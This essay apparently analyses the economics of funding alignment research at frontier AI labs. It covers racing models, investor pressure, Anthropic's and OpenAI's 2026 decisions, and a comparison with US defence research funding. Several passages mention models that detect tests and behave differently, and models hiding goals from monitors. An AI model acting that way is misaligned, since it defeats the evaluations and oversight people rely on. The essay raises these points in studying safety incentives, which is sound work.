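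With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A narrower lead raises the danger in the same way as greater enmity, because both make the leader choose less safety. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

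*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition could lead companies to cut spending on safety. One company spends less on safety, security and studying the effects of its systems so that it can develop them faster. This lowers its competitors' expected ranking, so they cut their own spending in these areas to catch up. In the worst case, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth it, even counting the winner's gains in reputation, staff and customers.

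#### More firms and more money

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model competitors that divide their budgets between performance and safety, where the price of compute affects both. They find that when the competitors are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance grows faster than safety as spending rises. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the risk arbitrarily low, presumably because that competitor no longer has to worry about being overtaken. But subsidising a company that is only slightly more cautious than the rest often increases the risk.

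The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off as a result.

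An example with invented numbers shows how that last result can happen even when firms act rationally. A firm would lose 10 in a catastrophe and gain 4 by winning the race. If it stays out, there is a 20% chance that its rivals cause a catastrophe, so its expected loss is 2. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, but the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected result is then −2.2 + 0.78, or about −1.4. Joining is therefore better than staying out, although the firm would do better still if nobody raced. In UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026), Dziuda says that firms race "because other firms are racing".

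In this model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. The risk of catastrophe falls when there are few firms, because each can spend the money on safety as well as speed, and rises when there are many. It is unknown whether five frontier labs count as few or many, so it is unclear from the model whether the $81.3 billion that investors put into Anthropic's share sale raises or lowers the risk.

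#### How much the contest contributes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the contest for commercial leadership from labs' other reasons to hurry. Gan considers three labs that each devote half their compute to capability research and 5% to safety. They start with an AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. Speeding up improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and the lab considers the added danger to itself but ignores the danger to the other two.

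The racing labs finish in 18 months. If a common rule set the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest. At the racing pace, one more month would reduce the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083, while a lab that ignored the prize would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075.

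This result is less of a discovery than it seems, because Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level produces that choice. Anything the other forces don't explain is therefore attributed to the contest. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's average contribution to the gap in risk falls from 65% to 44%.

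Gan's model holds the safety share fixed and leaves customers' payments out of the labs' goals, so it explains why labs hurry but not why they would favour products. In practice, hurrying and favouring products are connected, because a lab pays for its next training run partly with the revenue from its last one.

#### Would rivals follow a lab that slowed down?

The models differ on what one cautious lab could achieve. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to slowing down, according to UChicago Harris. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, and that with other kinds of prize they might not slow down at all. Anthropic acts as if the less hopeful view were right. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what other labs do, but will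 pace its development only if the whole industry does the same.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual description of competition between AI labs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. That stops being true if racing is likely enough to destroy the racer, and a lab that expects its rivals to hold back may then do best to hold back too. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh that Gan describes, the race continues indefinitely if the risk is low and cannot happen if the risk is high. Much would then depend on how large the least worried lab believes the risk is.

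These models show what follows if safety work slows a lab down and the prize for coming first is large. They don't prove that real labs spend less on safety because of competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also classes the models by Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static, meaning that each firm decides only once. Real labs watch each other and revise their plans every few months, so they have more chances to cooperate, but also to panic.

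### Investors who want early returns

Cancer drugs provide some of the best evidence that companies avoid slow research. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses the fact that companies usually patent a drug before testing it. The patent runs during the trial, so a long trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition. Trials take longest for patients who are likely to survive longest, because researchers have to wait to see whether the drug helped. For example, a trial for prostate cancer that had spread took 3 years, while one for prostate cancer that hadn't spread took 18.

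Budish and colleagues compared US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 across types and stages of the disease. Companies ran fewer trials where patients lived longer, and two comparisons suggest that the longer wait for results was the reason. The pattern was much weaker for blood cancers, where regulators accept early signs such as changes in blood counts as evidence that a drug works. It was also weaker in trials with public funding. Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year.

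Alignment research shares drug development's problem of slow feedback, though not its patent deadlines. Blood counts give an early sign of whether a blood cancer treatment works, but nobody has an early measure that reliably shows whether an alignment method will control much more capable models. Better measurements might let companies see results before they lose patience with alignment research, as they did for blood cancers.

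Selling shares to the public may add to the pressure. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Bernstein studied US companies that had filed to go public. Weak companies may withdraw their filings more often, so a simple comparison with those that went ahead would be misleading. Bernstein therefore used movements of the Nasdaq share index in the two months after each filing, because a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. Going public left the number of patents roughly unchanged, but later patents cited the companies' new ones about 40% less. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less valuable work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying innovations.

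Anthropic went public too recently for anyone to look for such an effect. It is also an unusual case, because investors valued it at about $2 trillion when trading opened, nearly 30 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. People who pay that price are counting on profits many years away, so they are evidently willing to wait for returns from AI. They have less reason to be patient about alignment research whose benefits will go mostly to others. For a frontier lab, impatience probably matters less than the simpler problem that whoever funds the research can't keep the returns.

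Anthropic's contracts create a more concrete pressure for early revenue. It has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave a smaller total, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. But many of its largest customers can leave at short notice, and two of them provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep its products competitive every quarter, however patient its shareholders are. For most of its work, a frontier lab also has no way to recover part of its research costs through government contracts, as a defence contractor can.

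### Customers who want reliable models

If customers pay for safety, the market will supply at least some of it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei made this case to Fortune, saying that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, so Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips safety precautions may be discovered, in which case nobody adopts its product. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a team's speed. Against a careful rival, the team then gets two-thirds of the market instead of half, provided it isn't discovered. Ignoring the cost of the precautions, skipping them is more profitable on average in each round if the chance of discovery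 is below 25%.

A customer such as a bank will soon notice if a model invents figures or deletes files, but it can't tell whether the model would behave differently with more power. The lab may not be able to tell either. Anthropic acknowledges a "significant limitation" in its ability to assess safety because a model may detect a test. Customers therefore reward the part of alignment that they experience as reliability, which already overlaps with product work.

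Customers can also pay for products with weaker safeguards. Anthropic filters biology questions to stop people from using its models to make weapons, and the filter blocks many legitimate questions. It protects everyone but inconveniences only the biologists who dislike it. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes win business by advertising their looser restrictions.

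### Owners bound to a mission

A company whose owners care about more than profit might fund alignment anyway. Anthropic has gone further than most companies to set itself up this way, through its public-benefit status, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' voting majority. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a single "Class F" share carries that majority, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares.

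So shareholders can't force Anthropic to cut its alignment research or to do more of it. The public, whose safety is at stake, can't force it to do more either. The outcome depends on how the founders use their discretion. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't assure investors that it will achieve its stated purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust is a good general governance body but doubts that it is one for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' special share starts to wind down once two or fewer founders or their successors remain in the group that holds it.

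Anthropic's founders also stand to gain from the company's growth. Together they own about 10% of it, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that they have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, which greatly weakens the ordinary profit motive. Anthropic will also put 5% of its shares into a fund for public purposes and may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half. These arrangements still reward growth, because a higher share price means more to give away. The uses announced so far, such as donations to nonprofits and help for workers displaced by AI, don't include a larger alignment budget.

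A committed owner still faces competitors. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top": by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, Anthropic would raise standards across the industry. He argues that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. If he is right, falling behind would hurt the mission as well as the business, which gives the founders their own reason to give chips to capability research. Anthropic also argues in its prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The governance structure protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but the founders could still take money from alignment research because they believe the company needs to lead.

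### What Anthropic says and does

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer use and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It described the returns to its safety investments as unclear and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. These statements, which The Indian Express took from Reuters' review of the draft, closely match the economic argument for why money moves towards products.

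Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so an admission there is weak evidence of how managers think. The remark about cadence is stronger evidence because the company's behaviour fits it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) describes as a response to OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had asked for everyone to slow down together, so the release didn't contradict his essay, but it shows how little the company thinks it can slow down alone.

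Anthropic has also made decisions that cost it money, and Amodei listed several from the past year in his reply to a critic, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. The company had its "Mythos-class" models in February but withheld general release until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei estimates that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The company also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and it went through a damaging dispute with the US Department of Defense over military uses of Claude. Calvin had pointed to Anthropic's heavy use of compute to speed up its own AI research and to its decision to drop a commitment to slow or stop alone if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei called the first ordinary business and defended the second as necessary flexibility.

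The decisions on Amodei's list are good evidence that Anthropic does not simply maximise profit. But as Mowshowitz summarises them, they concern which products the company sells, to whom, how soon, and what laws it supports, not how much it spends on alignment research. A lab can delay a product for months without giving its alignment team any more chips.

### OpenAI's move towards ChatGPT

OpenAI is a more direct example of resources moving from research to a product. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), drawing on 10 current and former employees, reported that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who weren't working on language models often had their requests refused or received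 too little to test their ideas.

The move came soon after pressure from competitors. Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's models on independent tests, and in December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026. He had wanted to work on models that keep learning without forgetting what they know. OpenAI repeatedly denied him more compute, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought the existing approach was more promising.

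Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, including hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, because Chen may see research on the next language model as foundational while a colleague whose project lost its computing power sees it as product work. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle the matter.

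These reports are only indirect evidence about alignment. Tworek's project was capability research, and Altman's order also postponed products, including advertising and a shopping assistant. The teams behind OpenAI's video and image generators also felt neglected. OpenAI was concentrating on its main source of revenue at the expense of everything else, and an alignment project would have had to compete for the same credits. The case closest to safety was Andrea Vallone's. She led research on how ChatGPT should behave and later joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot.

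OpenAI reorganised its safety work a few months later, having already dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In August it reportedly disbanded the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, as part of a restructuring described in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). A merger can bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, or leave them with less power to object, and neither change shows how much compute or how many staff the work gained or lost. The costly pause and safeguards that followed the Hugging Face break-in are easier to explain. OpenAI could see that accident,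 and it threatened the company's business, so in that case its commercial interest matched the public's.

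## How defence-sector research incentives differ

A frontier lab funds alignment research from revenue and investors' money, and no customer has agreed to buy the results. An American defence contractor can charge part of its speculative research to its main customer and can expect a large profit if that customer later adopts the result. This makes long-term research much cheaper for the contractor, although contractors still spend most of the money on low-risk work.

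### One buyer with several ways to pay

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is often a contractor's main or only customer. It publishes its budgets and the technologies it wants, and contractors plan around them. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrow market whose single buyer may tolerate a lot of risk and has immense buying power when a project succeeds. An AI lab sells to many customers, few of whom could say what they will want in ten years.

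The Department pays for some research directly, through contracts that set the objectives, using money Congress has appropriated for research, development and testing. Contractors also choose projects of their own, known as independent research and development (IR&D), and recover part of the cost through the overhead on their government contracts. *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), put these repayments at $4 billion to $5 billion a year. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was about twice that annual amount.

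Independent research and development (IR&D) is the closest defence equivalent to a lab's alignment research, because the company picks the projects and nobody has ordered the results. The main rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs*, covers basic research, applied research, development and concept studies, but not work that a grant or contract already requires. A contractor can recover the cost if it is "allocable", meaning that the government's contracts bear only their fair share, and "reasonable", meaning roughly what a prudent business would spend. With narrow exceptions, the contractor can't charge for research it did in earlier years.

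Since 1 February 2026, the Department of War's contracting officers have used an overhauled edition of the federal cost rules. Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025) reproduces the contents list, which shows independent research and development (IR&D) under the same section number. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31* (2026) sets out the Department's additional conditions. A major contractor, broadly one that charged more than $11 million of IR&D and bidding costs to the relevant contracts in the previous year, must report its projects to a government database. It can then recover either those contracts' share of its IR&D costs or the IR&D costs that its chief executive determines will advance the Department's future technology, whichever is lower.

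The chief executive's role reflects a long argument over how much control the buyer should have. A 1991 law let the Secretary of Defense restrict repayment to projects of potential interest to the Department. In 2016, Congress let the contractor's chief executive decide which projects qualified. The same year, the Department began requiring major contractors to discuss each project with an official before starting it, but it dropped the requirement in 2018 after companies complained about the burden. The Department of Defense (2023) issued its final rule on the 2016 law more than six years after Congress passed the law.

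### A dollar of research at a contractor and at a lab

Suppose a contractor spends a dollar of its independent research and development (IR&D) money on a new material for radar. The company adds the dollar to its other overheads, such as legal and accounting costs, and spreads the total across all its business. Suppose also that 70% of that business is defence contracts that repay actual costs, 20% is fixed-price defence contracts, and 10% is commercial.

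Of the dollar spent on research, the contractor gets 70 cents back from the first group. It gets another 20 cents if it forecast the spending before agreeing its fixed prices, because those prices then include the spending. It bears the last 10 cents itself, so the research costs it between 10 and 30 cents. The research also raises its overheads, which makes its next bid more expensive.

Defence contractors are rewarded for successful research through production contracts. Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argues that defence procurement has to reward innovation by letting companies earn more on these contracts than they need to cover their costs, including the cost of capital. Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate the value of these rewards for twelve major aerospace projects and found that they were large. The buyer has some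 control over their size. Rogerson (1992), in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*, explains that the Department of Defense often has only one possible supplier, so it bases the price on expected production costs and calculates the profit under a set of regulations.

If the radar project has a 5% chance of leading to production, the contractor breaks even with a prize of $2 to $6 for each dollar of research. A company that bore the whole cost would need $20.

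At an AI lab, a dollar of alignment research might buy chip time to test whether a monitor can detect a model that is hiding a goal. No contract reimburses the lab for any of it. If the experiment fails, the lab loses the dollar and whatever it could have earned by using the chips for something else, which could be several dollars when customers want more compute than the lab has. If the experiment succeeds, there is no production contract to win, though the lab may sell a more reliable model or avoid an accident. With a 5% chance of success, those benefits would have to be worth at least $20 to the lab for it to break even, and much of the value of alignment research goes to other people.

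Selling AI to the military doesn't much change how labs fund alignment research. According to Polsinelli's *FY2026 NDAA*, a law firm's guide to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, section 1826 exempts "nontraditional" contractors from the federal cost principles, which include the rule on independent research and development (IR&D). A contractor is nontraditional if it has done no defence work under full government cost accounting in the past year, and Polsinelli lists AI companies among the common examples. The exemption spares them a great deal of paperwork. But because the Department judges whether their price is reasonable instead of reviewing their costs, an exempt lab has to fund its alignment research from that price, as it does with any other customer.

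### Who pays, who decides and who can stop

| | Defence research contract | IR&D | Alignment research at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The Department | The contractor, which recovers part of the cost from the Department | The lab, from revenue and investors' money |
| Who bears the cost of failure? | Mostly the Department, if the contract repays costs | Both | The lab, though a catastrophe would mostly harm other people |
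| Who defines success? | The Department, in the contract | The contractor at first, then the Department when it decides what to buy | The lab |
| How long will the payer wait? | Often many years, if Congress keeps providing money | The Department repays costs as they arise, but the contractor may wait years for a production contract | As long as managers prefer the research to other uses of the chips |
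| Who can stop the work? | The Department or Congress | The contractor, though auditors can refuse repayment | The lab's managers |

An IR&D team can misjudge what the Department needs, but it finds out when the company wins or loses a contract. An alignment team has no customer who can test its work this way. Its managers decide both whether the research succeeded and whether product teams should have its chips.

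### What contractors choose to research

If cheap research were enough to make companies take long-term risks, many independent research and development (IR&D) projects should be risky and long-term. To check this, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) drew a random sample of 444 of the 13,679 projects that contractors completed between 2014 and 2018. Two reviewers classified each project and settled their disagreements.

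The reviewers judged 67% of the projects incremental, meaning low-risk work that companies could quickly build into products. They judged about 14% (95% confidence interval: 11% to 17%) potentially disruptive, with a higher risk of failure but a chance of a breakthrough. They couldn't classify the other 19%. If those projects divided the same way as the rest, the disruptive share would be about 17%. Basic research made up less than 3% of the sample.

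For an earlier report, GAO interviewed innovative commercial companies, which generally put about 20% of their R&D money into disruptive work. Defence contractors therefore seem no more adventurous than companies that get no such repayment, and possibly less. The comparison is rough because the contractors' figure is a share of projects, while the commercial companies' figure is a share of money. GAO found the cost data too unreliable to use, and the database doesn't describe classified projects, which may include some of the most ambitious ones.

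GAO also compared all 2,242 projects completed in 2018 with the Department's ten modernisation priorities, such as quantum science and directed-energy weapons, and found that only 38% matched. Neither the Department nor the contractors were aiming for a complete match. Contractors told GAO that they had to meet the Department's existing needs to stay profitable, while many of the priorities were still years from use. Repayment lowers the cost of speculative research, but most of the profit still comes from things the Department will buy soon. If alignment research became cheaper for an AI lab, the lab would have a similar reason to choose the projects most likely to improve its next model.

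The Department does little to steer these choices. In one set of negotiations over future overhead rates, officials questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in proposed IR&D costs and removed $202 million, or 1.4% of the total. These checks assess whether a cost is eligible, and GAO found that nobody reviewed the projects as part of the Department's technology planning. GAO recommended an annual review, and the Department agreed. GAO's web page for *Defense Science and Technology* still lists that recommendation as open, in an entry last updated in July 2023.

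### Whether public money displaces private research

Government funding for research may only replace money that companies would have spent anyway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tests this with data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. A simple correlation would be misleading, because governments may favour industries where private research is already growing. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defence R&D, which depend much more on military and political events than on an industry's prospects.

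"The Intellectual Spoils of War? Defense R&D, Productivity, and International Spillovers" found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led, on average, to an additional 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. The extra private research also raised productivity.

These are percentages, so the effect in dollars depends on how much the government and companies already spend. If a government spends $100 million on an industry's research and companies spend $400 million, another $10 million of public money would bring $20 million to $24 million of private money. If the starting amounts were reversed, another $40 million of public money would bring only $5 million to $6 million. American contractors have also traditionally reported IR&D as company-funded even when the government repays part of it. Some of the apparent private increase in the US could therefore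 be public money, though this wouldn't affect the results for French firms.

Public funding needn't drive out private funding, which is encouraging for alignment research. But Moretti and colleagues measured all private R&D, and a lab that received public money for alignment might do more research of every kind. If most of the additional private spending went to capability research, alignment's share of the lab's budget could fall even as its funding rose.

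### Letting researchers propose the project

The single buyer also has to decide how precisely to specify what it wants. The US Air Force runs competitions for small research awards under the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Traditionally it asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

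Howell and colleagues compared the two types using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Evaluators scored every proposal, and the available budget determined the cutoff for winning. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a sudden difference in their later success is probably due to the award.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points. The average chance across the sample was about 16.5%. An open award also raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 12 points and a patent by about 9. Winning a specified award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did seem to make firms more likely to win further SBIR awards, which suggests that some were learning to rely on the programme for funding, although the statistical evidence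 for this is weak. The open awards had better results despite being smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000.

The estimate for defence contracts has a wide margin of error, but the difference between open and specified competitions held up under many alternative methods. Open competitions also attracted younger firms, which could have explained their success, so Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before applying to an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, so the freedom to propose a project seems to matter in itself.

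Alignment funders also don't know in advance which methods will work, so they have good reason to let researchers propose them. But Howell and colleagues attribute much of the Air Force's success to firms adapting technology they were already developing for private customers. Investors became more interested because the firms might later win much larger military contracts. Alignment research with no commercial use has neither private customers nor the prospect of such contracts. A funder that copied the Air Force's measures of success, such as patents and venture capital, would tend to choose alignment projects that companies already have a reason to pay for.

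### Safety as a contract requirement

Defence contractors do a lot of safety work because they can't complete a contract without it. The US Department of Defense can require a contractor to follow MIL-STD-882E, its 2012 standard for system safety. The contractor lists the ways a system could cause harm and rates each hazard by severity and probability. It then reduces the risk, verifies that the changes work and documents the risk that remains.

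The standard ranks a hazard that could kill someone as "catastrophic". Under its suggested thresholds, the risk is "high" if the chance of this happening over the life of an item is at least one in a thousand, and "serious" if it is lower than that but at least one in a million. Engineers should remove a hazard through the design if they can, and rely on warnings or training only when better options aren't practical. A government official, not the contractor, must decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and higher risks require a more senior official.

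The standard treats software differently because engineers can rarely estimate its probability of failure from past data. It instead sets the amount of analysis and testing by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. Software that can cause a catastrophe before a person has time to intervene needs the most analysis and testing. This approach suits AI agents, whose chance of serious misbehaviour is also unknown.

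US law requires major weapon systems to undergo realistic operational tests before full-rate production. An office outside the programme buying the system oversees these tests, and the law bars the contractor's staff from most roles in them.

These requirements turn safety work into near-term product work. The buyer pays for it in the contract price, and a contractor that neglects it risks losing the production contract. At a frontier lab, the closest equivalents are evaluations before a model's release and monitoring systems such as OpenAI's. But the lab sets the thresholds, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and can change the rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally. Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company is a step towards independent testing, but it is voluntary and doesn't by itself give the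 evaluators power to block a release.

Even under a binding requirement, labs would spend mainly on applying known methods. Engineers can test whether a missile's safety catch works, but they have no reliable test of whether a model is hiding a goal. A customer or regulator who demanded such a test would give labs a strong reason to develop one, much as a production contract rewards the developer of a new radar. If the demand came before anyone knew how to meet it, labs might produce documents that satisfy the inspector instead of a working test.

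### Where the defence model fails

Defence buyers can wait years for research results, but Congress normally funds them one year at a time. When it misses the budget deadline, it usually passes a temporary measure that holds spending near the previous year's level and prevents most new projects from starting. A five-year research programme therefore depends on five budgets, any of which could cut it for reasons unrelated to its results. A rich AI lab could commit all the money for a five-year alignment project at the start.

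Procurement can also crowd out ambitious research even when no research budget is cut. From 2014 to 2018, IR&D repayments grew by about 12% a year and the Department's own science and technology funding by about 5%, according to GAO. Contractors choose what IR&D to pursue, and most of it is incremental. Howell and colleagues found that, as mergers reduced the number of the largest contractors over recent decades, the quality of their innovation declined relative to the private sector, even though their profits and assets grew substantially. Having a large, secure customer may have reduced their need to take risks.

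Many results are never used. The military can adopt a technology from an SBIR project only through a further contract, and 16.5% of firms in the Air Force study's sample had won one by early 2023. The sample includes firms whose proposals lost, and some research should fail. But specified awards didn't improve a firm's chances, even though the Air Force had asked for those specific technologies. An alignment programme could have the same problem if an outside team developed a good method but no lab had a reason to use it in training.

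### What could carry over to alignment research

#### Cost recovery

An exact copy of IR&D would reimburse little of a frontier lab's alignment spending, because the government pays a company's overhead only in proportion to its share of the company's business. If the government provided 5% of a lab's sales, the lab would recover 5 cents of each dollar it spent on alignment, compared with 70 to 90 cents for the contractor in the example above.

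A government could instead repay a fixed share of a lab's spending on alignment research, regardless of who buys the lab's products. Suppose a lab already spends $1 billion a year on this research and raises that to $1.2 billion when the government offers to repay half. The government pays $600 million for $200 million of additional research, or $3 for each extra dollar. If it repaid half of only the spending above $1 billion, the same increase would cost it $100 million, or 50 cents for each extra dollar. The lab has the same incentive to expand in both cases, because it pays 50 cents of each additional dollar.

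Either version would have to exclude capability research, so the lab would have a reason to relabel that research as alignment. IR&D largely avoids this problem because it covers almost any research the company chooses. The IR&D rules let a contractor's chief executive decide what will help the Department, but letting a lab's chief executive decide what counts as alignment would encourage an overly broad definition.

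#### Tax credits

The US research tax credit rewards companies for spending above a base amount. A lab can presumably claim it for much of its experimental work, but the credit is as useful for capability research as for alignment, so it doesn't change the balance between them. A credit only for alignment would change that balance if auditors could enforce a definition of alignment research. It would be worth less at first to a lab that, like Anthropic, has operating losses and so owes little tax.

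#### Direct contracts

Direct contracts give a government the most control. It can pay for work with no commercial value, require the researchers to publish it, and choose teams outside the labs. Outside teams would still need access to the most capable models, and only the labs can provide that access.

Contracts with the labs themselves have a different weakness, because they repay costs but not lost sales. A lab short of chips would choose between a government that covers a dollar of chip time and customers who might pay several dollars for it. A government could offer a profit on the research, as it does on weapons, or supply the chips itself. Supplying chips would more reliably increase alignment research, as long as the lab didn't move its own chips to other work in response.

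#### Safety requirements and prizes

Defence customers can refuse to buy a system that fails its safety tests, which is the strongest feature of the defence model. A government could do the same when it buys AI, and promise large purchases to labs that meet a demanding standard. However, a lab that makes 5% of its sales to the government could afford to lose that business, whereas many defence contractors would have no other buyer. The government would also define what counts as safe. The Department of Defense has already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so a lab that relied on the military to reward its safety work might find that the military wanted fewer restrictions.

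## How large the alignment share should be

A lab should move resources into alignment research until one more unit would prevent only as much expected loss as the value it would produce elsewhere. This rule depends on what the next unit would achieve, which can differ greatly from the average return on past spending. An alignment team may have done excellent work but have no good use for more chips, or it may have found little because the experiment it needs is too big for its allocation.

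To apply the rule, a lab has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm it would do and how much research reduces the danger. Nobody has measured any of these well, so people who accept the same rule can reach very different shares.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab spends a share *s* of its annual budget on alignment research, and the probability of a catastrophe is then

*p*(*s*) = *p*₀ × *e*^(−*ks*)

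where *p*₀ is the probability without any alignment research, *k* is the productivity of the research and *e* is the constant 2.718. Each extra percentage point of the budget removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. With *k* = 10, that proportion is about 10%. A catastrophe would cost *L* times the annual budget.

Measured in budgets, the lab's spending on alignment plus its expected loss is *s* + *L* × *p*(*s*). An extra dollar of alignment research reduces the expected loss by *k* × *L* × *p*(*s*) dollars. The lab should stop when that amount has fallen to one dollar, which gives

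best share = ln(*k* × *p*₀ × *L*) / *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is below 0, the lab should spend nothing on alignment. If it is above 1, the lab should spend its whole budget. The table uses *p*₀ = 5%.

| Productivity *k* | Remaining risk removed by one more percentage point | Best share if *L* = 10 | Best share if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
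| 1 | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | about 10% | 16% | 62% |
| 100 | 63% | 4% | 9% |

In the first row, research barely reduces the risk. Spending the whole budget on it would lower the risk from 5% to about 4.95%. Even if a catastrophe costs 1,000 budgets, that reduction is worth only half a budget, or half of what the lab would spend. The lab should therefore spend nothing on alignment research, even though the danger is large.

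In the last row, research is so effective that the lab soon removes all the risk worth removing. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 budgets, spending 9% of the budget on alignment lowers the risk to about 0.001%, and further work would cost more than it saved. The best share can therefore be small either because alignment research is nearly useless or because it is extremely effective.

The 100% in the second row is unrealistic because a lab that spent everything on alignment would have no revenue the following year. The example assumes that every dollar taken from other work would have been equally valuable there, but a real lab would cut its least valuable projects first.

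Anthropic's operating expenses were running at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example would lose the equivalent of about 21 annual budgets in a catastrophe, and the world would lose about 1,570. With *k* = 10, the best alignment share would be 24% if the company counted only its own loss and 67% if it counted everyone's.

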